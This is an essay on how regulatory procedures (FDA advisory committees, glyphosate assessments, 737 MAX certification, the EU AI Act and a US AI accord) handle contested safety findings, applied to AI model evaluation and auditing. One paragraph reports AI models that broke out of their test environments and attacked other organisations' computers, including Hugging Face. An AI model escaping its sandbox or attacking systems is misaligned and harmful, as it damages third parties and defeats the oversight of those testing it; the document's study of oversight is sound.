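The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) advisory committees work somewhat like a science court. Outside specialists read the evidence on a drug, question the company and the agency's own reviewers in a public meeting, listen to members of the public and vote. The vote does not bind the FDA. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross compared votes with decisions from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency went against its committees about a fifth of the time, usually by making a stricter decision.

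The FDA was more lenient with aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed not to work, then found a benefit in one of them when it analysed more data. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether it was reasonable to treat that trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

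The FDA approved the drug the following June through a faster route, because it cleared plaques from the brain and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients. The agency had not asked the committee to vote on that argument, and three committee members resigned. An agency can therefore hold a proper hearing on one question and base its decision on another. An AI company could do the same by asking its auditors whether a model can hack and then releasing the model because its safeguards were good.

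The hearing still had an effect. It left a public record of the experts' views, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, decided in 2022 to cover the drug only for patients in trials. Biogen gave up on the drug in 2024. The FDA's approval was legally final, but the people who had to pay for or prescribe the drug did not treat the matter as settled.

### Two verdicts on a weedkiller

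In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

IARC and EFSA disagreed about glyphosate partly because they examined different things. IARC looked at glyphosate and at the products sold to farmers, which contain other chemicals, and used only publicly available studies. EFSA looked at glyphosate alone, and its evidence included unpublished studies that manufacturers had paid for. The usual explanation is that IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while a food regulator asks whether it will do so at the doses people encounter. This is incomplete because EFSA was also judging whether glyphosate can cause cancer.

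Tests of AI models can produce the same kind of disagreement. With GPT-5.6 Sol and the DNA screening tool, one evaluator could have reported that the model refused and another that it had the underlying ability, and both would have been right. A procedure that set the question beforehand would at least stop people from treating the two reports as contradictory.

The secrecy of the evidence was easier to deal with. In 2019 an EU court ordered EFSA to release more of the manufacturers' studies on glyphosate, and the EU passed a law that makes companies' safety studies public early in the process. These changes let critics check the verdict, but they did not end the dispute. In 2023 the member states could not agree on whether to keep glyphosate on the market, and the European Commission renewed its licence for ten years.

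### A certificate that everyone accepted

The Boeing 737 MAX received its American safety certificate in 2017, and airlines and foreign regulators accepted it. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly showed that the plane was climbing too steeply.

The certification process had detailed published standards and an experienced regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA did much of the checking. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and an international panel of regulators later found that the FAA's staff had never had complete information about the system. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds. After the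 crashes, American accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests of that assumption had left out the other alarms that a broken sensor would set off.

In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. Grounding a certified aircraft meant admitting that the certificate was wrong, and after the second crash the FAA was among the last major regulators to ground the planes.

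### How the EU can act on a finding

The EU's AI Act has separate procedures for AI systems, such as hiring tools, and for the general-purpose models that chatbots run on. National authorities handle most systems, and the European Commission's AI Office handles the models.

Suppose a French authority has good reason to think a hiring tool violates applicants' rights. Under *Article 79* of the Act, it must test the tool against all the Act's requirements. If the tool fails, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. An older product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), gives the company at least 10 working days to reply before the order. The order must state its exact grounds and how the company can challenge it. In an emergency the authority may act at once, but it must then hear the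 company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

If the company does not comply, France can provisionally ban the tool. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, and pass on the company's arguments. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the ban breaks EU law, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult France and the company, and to decide whether the ban is justified within six months of the notification. If the Commission upholds the ban, every member state must restrict the tool. Otherwise, France must lift its ban. The deadlines are shorter for practices that the Act prohibits.

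Counting silence as agreement stops a dispute from dragging on, but a weak finding could become official because 26 other countries were too busy to object. Article 82 is a better safeguard against bad tests because it lets authorities act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement of the Act but is still dangerous. A company therefore cannot answer evidence of harm by pointing to its certificate.

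According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law of July 2026 postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply to tools for hiring, welfare and policing from 2 December 2027, and to AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, the French authority can test a hiring tool against only a few of the Act's own requirements.

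The Act's ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. People can complain to the authorities about a breach or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Few other formal rights in the field belong to the people an AI system harms.

### The AI Office's powers over models

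The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a model. The implementing rules that SpringLex (2025) reproduces give the Office two weeks to process a complete alert. The Office can demand information and, if the answers are inadequate, use Article 92 to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

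*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to look for ties between an expert and any AI company going back at least 12 months, and it lets a company submit reasoned objections to the expert. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, which protects the test questions.

If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", Article 93 lets the Commission ask the company to reduce the risk. The Commission may also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before any such request, the AI Office can hold a formal dialogue with the company and make its promises binding. Many cases may end with a fix agreed this way and no ruling on whether the finding was correct.

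A fine requires more procedure. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can then see the evidence in the case file. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by the company can usually read the confidential parts, but may not share them with the company. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the fixes fail or the risk changes significantly. The Commission both investigates and decides the case, so the only independent decision comes from the EU's Court of Justice, on appeal.

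In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the company broke the Act. The regulation does not require a hearing or set an expiry date for this measure. The general right to be heard in EU law may fill part of that gap, but the drafters could easily have copied the rule for products, under which the authority hears the company afterwards and reviews its decision.

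The Office began using these powers in late August, when it sent its first requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not properly described their training data. In October the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. But the Commission said it had so far only asked questions and was assessing the answers.

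Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the incidents themselves, so the findings are hardly in dispute. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A court can settle that disagreement, but more testing can't because the question is a legal one.

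### Auditors before standards

The United States has chosen to rely on companies' promises rather than a formal procedure. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee is to receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

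Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge, contains no detailed testing standards, and names no auditors (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). It also doesn't prescribe a single testing method, so the six companies could each pass a quite different audit (Kumari, *US AI accord*).

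On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Board committees will "aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

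The auditors will start work up to a month before the standards are in place. An auditor who helps to write a client's rules will later have to judge whether those rules were good enough. The companies could avoid some of this conflict by adopting AEF-1, the evaluators' own minimum working conditions, but the Accord's four layers don't require them to.

The board committee's duty to see problems fixed improves on merely hiring an auditor. However, the auditors report to the board, and the public may never learn what they found. The table compares the Accord with the EU's two routes and with American drug approval.

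| | US drug approval with a committee | EU: national authority | EU: AI Office (fines) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard fixed beforehand** | Yes, in law | Yes, though much of it applies only from December 2027 | Broad duties in the Act | Company standards, due 31 January 2027 |
| **Notice** | Company applies | Yes | Yes, through preliminary findings | Company hires the auditor |
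| **Disclosed evidence** | Papers published before the meeting | Exact grounds of the order | Case file, with secrets for outside advisers only | Reports go to the board |
| **Right of reply** | Company presents, and the public may speak | At least 10 working days, or afterwards if urgent | At least 21 days | Not specified |
| **Independent decider** | Experts advise, and the FDA decides | Commission, if countries disagree | Only on appeal | None |
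| **Written reasons** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| **Retest** | New trials | Not specified | Case can reopen if fixes fail | Internal team checks fixes |
| **Appeal** | Within the FDA, then courts | National courts | EU Court of Justice | None |

### Who has to prove what?

Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction think that evaluation regimes put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In their view, a company may release a model unless an outsider shows that it is dangerous, even though testers say that they cannot certify a model as safe. The campaigners want a law that requires companies to prove safety first. They also complain that testing uses money and talent that could have gone into passing such a law, and makes the companies look supervised in the meantime.

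The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which in AI is most of the time. Where it belongs depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing a safe model brings a benefit *B*, and releasing an unsafe one does damage *L*. If *p* is the chance that the model is unsafe, release is worthwhile only when

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If the damage would be no bigger than the benefit, *p* can be as high as 50%. A pass from the strict evaluator described earlier leaves a 17% chance that the model is unsafe, which is low enough for release. If the damage would be 100 times the benefit, *p* must be below 1%, which takes three independent passes from equally strict evaluators. For an irreversible disaster, the campaigners are right that an absence of bad findings is not enough.

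Moving the burden of proof to companies would not necessarily make anyone safer without good tests. Boeing had to prove that the 737 MAX was safe, and it met that requirement with a flawed analysis whose errors the regulator missed. Someone competent has to check a company's proof, and today's evaluators are the obvious people to do it. Tests also cannot prove that an AI system lacks an ability, so a law that demanded literal proof of safety would amount to a ban. Some of the campaigners want a ban, and they would do better to argue for it directly.

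American drug law shifted the burden of proof to companies in steps. Before 1938, the government could act against a bad medicine only after it was on sale. That year, after a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people, the law began requiring companies to submit safety evidence before selling a drug, though they could go ahead if the FDA did not object in time. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, companies also had to show that a drug worked and wait for approval. At each step, an agency already had staff who could read the evidence. This weakens the complaint that evaluators get in the way of regulation, but campaigners can fairly reply that each step also followed a disaster, and that some AI disasters might leave no chance to learn.

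Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how the United States could require approval for AI models, as it does for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. They think the courts would probably allow this, but Congress would have to pass a new law. They also warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

The Commerce Department reversed the burden of proof for Fable 5 in a single evening by requiring a licence. Two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company would have to do to get approval. A company can't meet the burden of proof unless it has been told what evidence would be enough.

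The EU divides the burden of proof oddly. From December 2027, the maker of a hiring tool must show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it, mostly by checking its own work. The makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they need no approval, and the Commission needs a substantiated concern before it can ask for changes on safety grounds. NPR reports that the Act recommends, but does not require, that these companies use outside evaluators. If the burden should depend on the stakes, the makers of these models should carry more of it than the maker of a hiring tool.

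### What procedure costs

Under the EU's rules for AI systems, a company that fought a finding at every stage could add about seven months to the time taken by the original tests: 10 working days for its reply, 15 for the correction period and six months for the Commission's decision. If AI hacking ability kept doubling at the pace that the AI Security Institute estimated in February, the newest models would be nearly three times as capable at hacking as the disputed model by the time the Commission ruled.

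Provisional bans reduce the danger to the public during those months, but they shift the burden to the company, which may turn out to be right. For a fast-moving product, a quick order followed by a compulsory hearing within days is probably better than a long hearing beforehand. This works only if the authority is willing to reverse itself, and the FAA's record shows how hard that can be.

Disclosing evidence can leak secrets, which in AI may include working methods of attack as well as commercial plans. The EU lets a few outside advisers see evidence that the company itself may not. These advisers must tell the Commission if they go to work for the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, though the regulation does not forbid it. This protects everyone's secrets reasonably well, but it prevents the company's engineers from reading some of the evidence against their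 own model, and they are the people most likely to spot a mistake in it.

Industry can also capture these procedures. Before the aducanumab meeting, the FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, and a congressional inquiry later found the approval process "rife with irregularities". The committee still declined to back the drug, which is a point in favour of using outside experts who vote in public.

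Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes a similar danger in the US executive order of June 2026. The order lets developers and officials choose "trusted partners" who get new models early, but it doesn't define the term. It also tells agencies to design the voluntary framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. The article argues that this suits the leading companies because they have the best access to the officials who will use that discretion.

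Smaller developers also seem to want the White House's AI framework published. Nolan reported their discontent in August (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026), and in September a group of advocates urged the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Publishing the rules would help, but an elaborate public procedure also favours big companies. OpenAI's lawyers can write a 50-page reply in 21 days more easily than a start-up can, and much more easily than a council of benefit recipients could.

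The worst drawback of formality is that it can make people trust a weak test. A lenient evaluator's approval is almost no evidence of safety, but with a hearing, a certificate and a government seal, people may trust it as much as a strict evaluator's, as passengers on the 737 MAX did.

Medical laboratories have a partial remedy. American laboratories that test patients' samples must regularly analyse specimens whose contents an outside body already knows, and they can lose the right to perform a test if they repeatedly fail. AI auditors could face the same check. A third party would plant known faults in some models, mix those models with sound ones, and publish how many of the faulty models each auditor approved.
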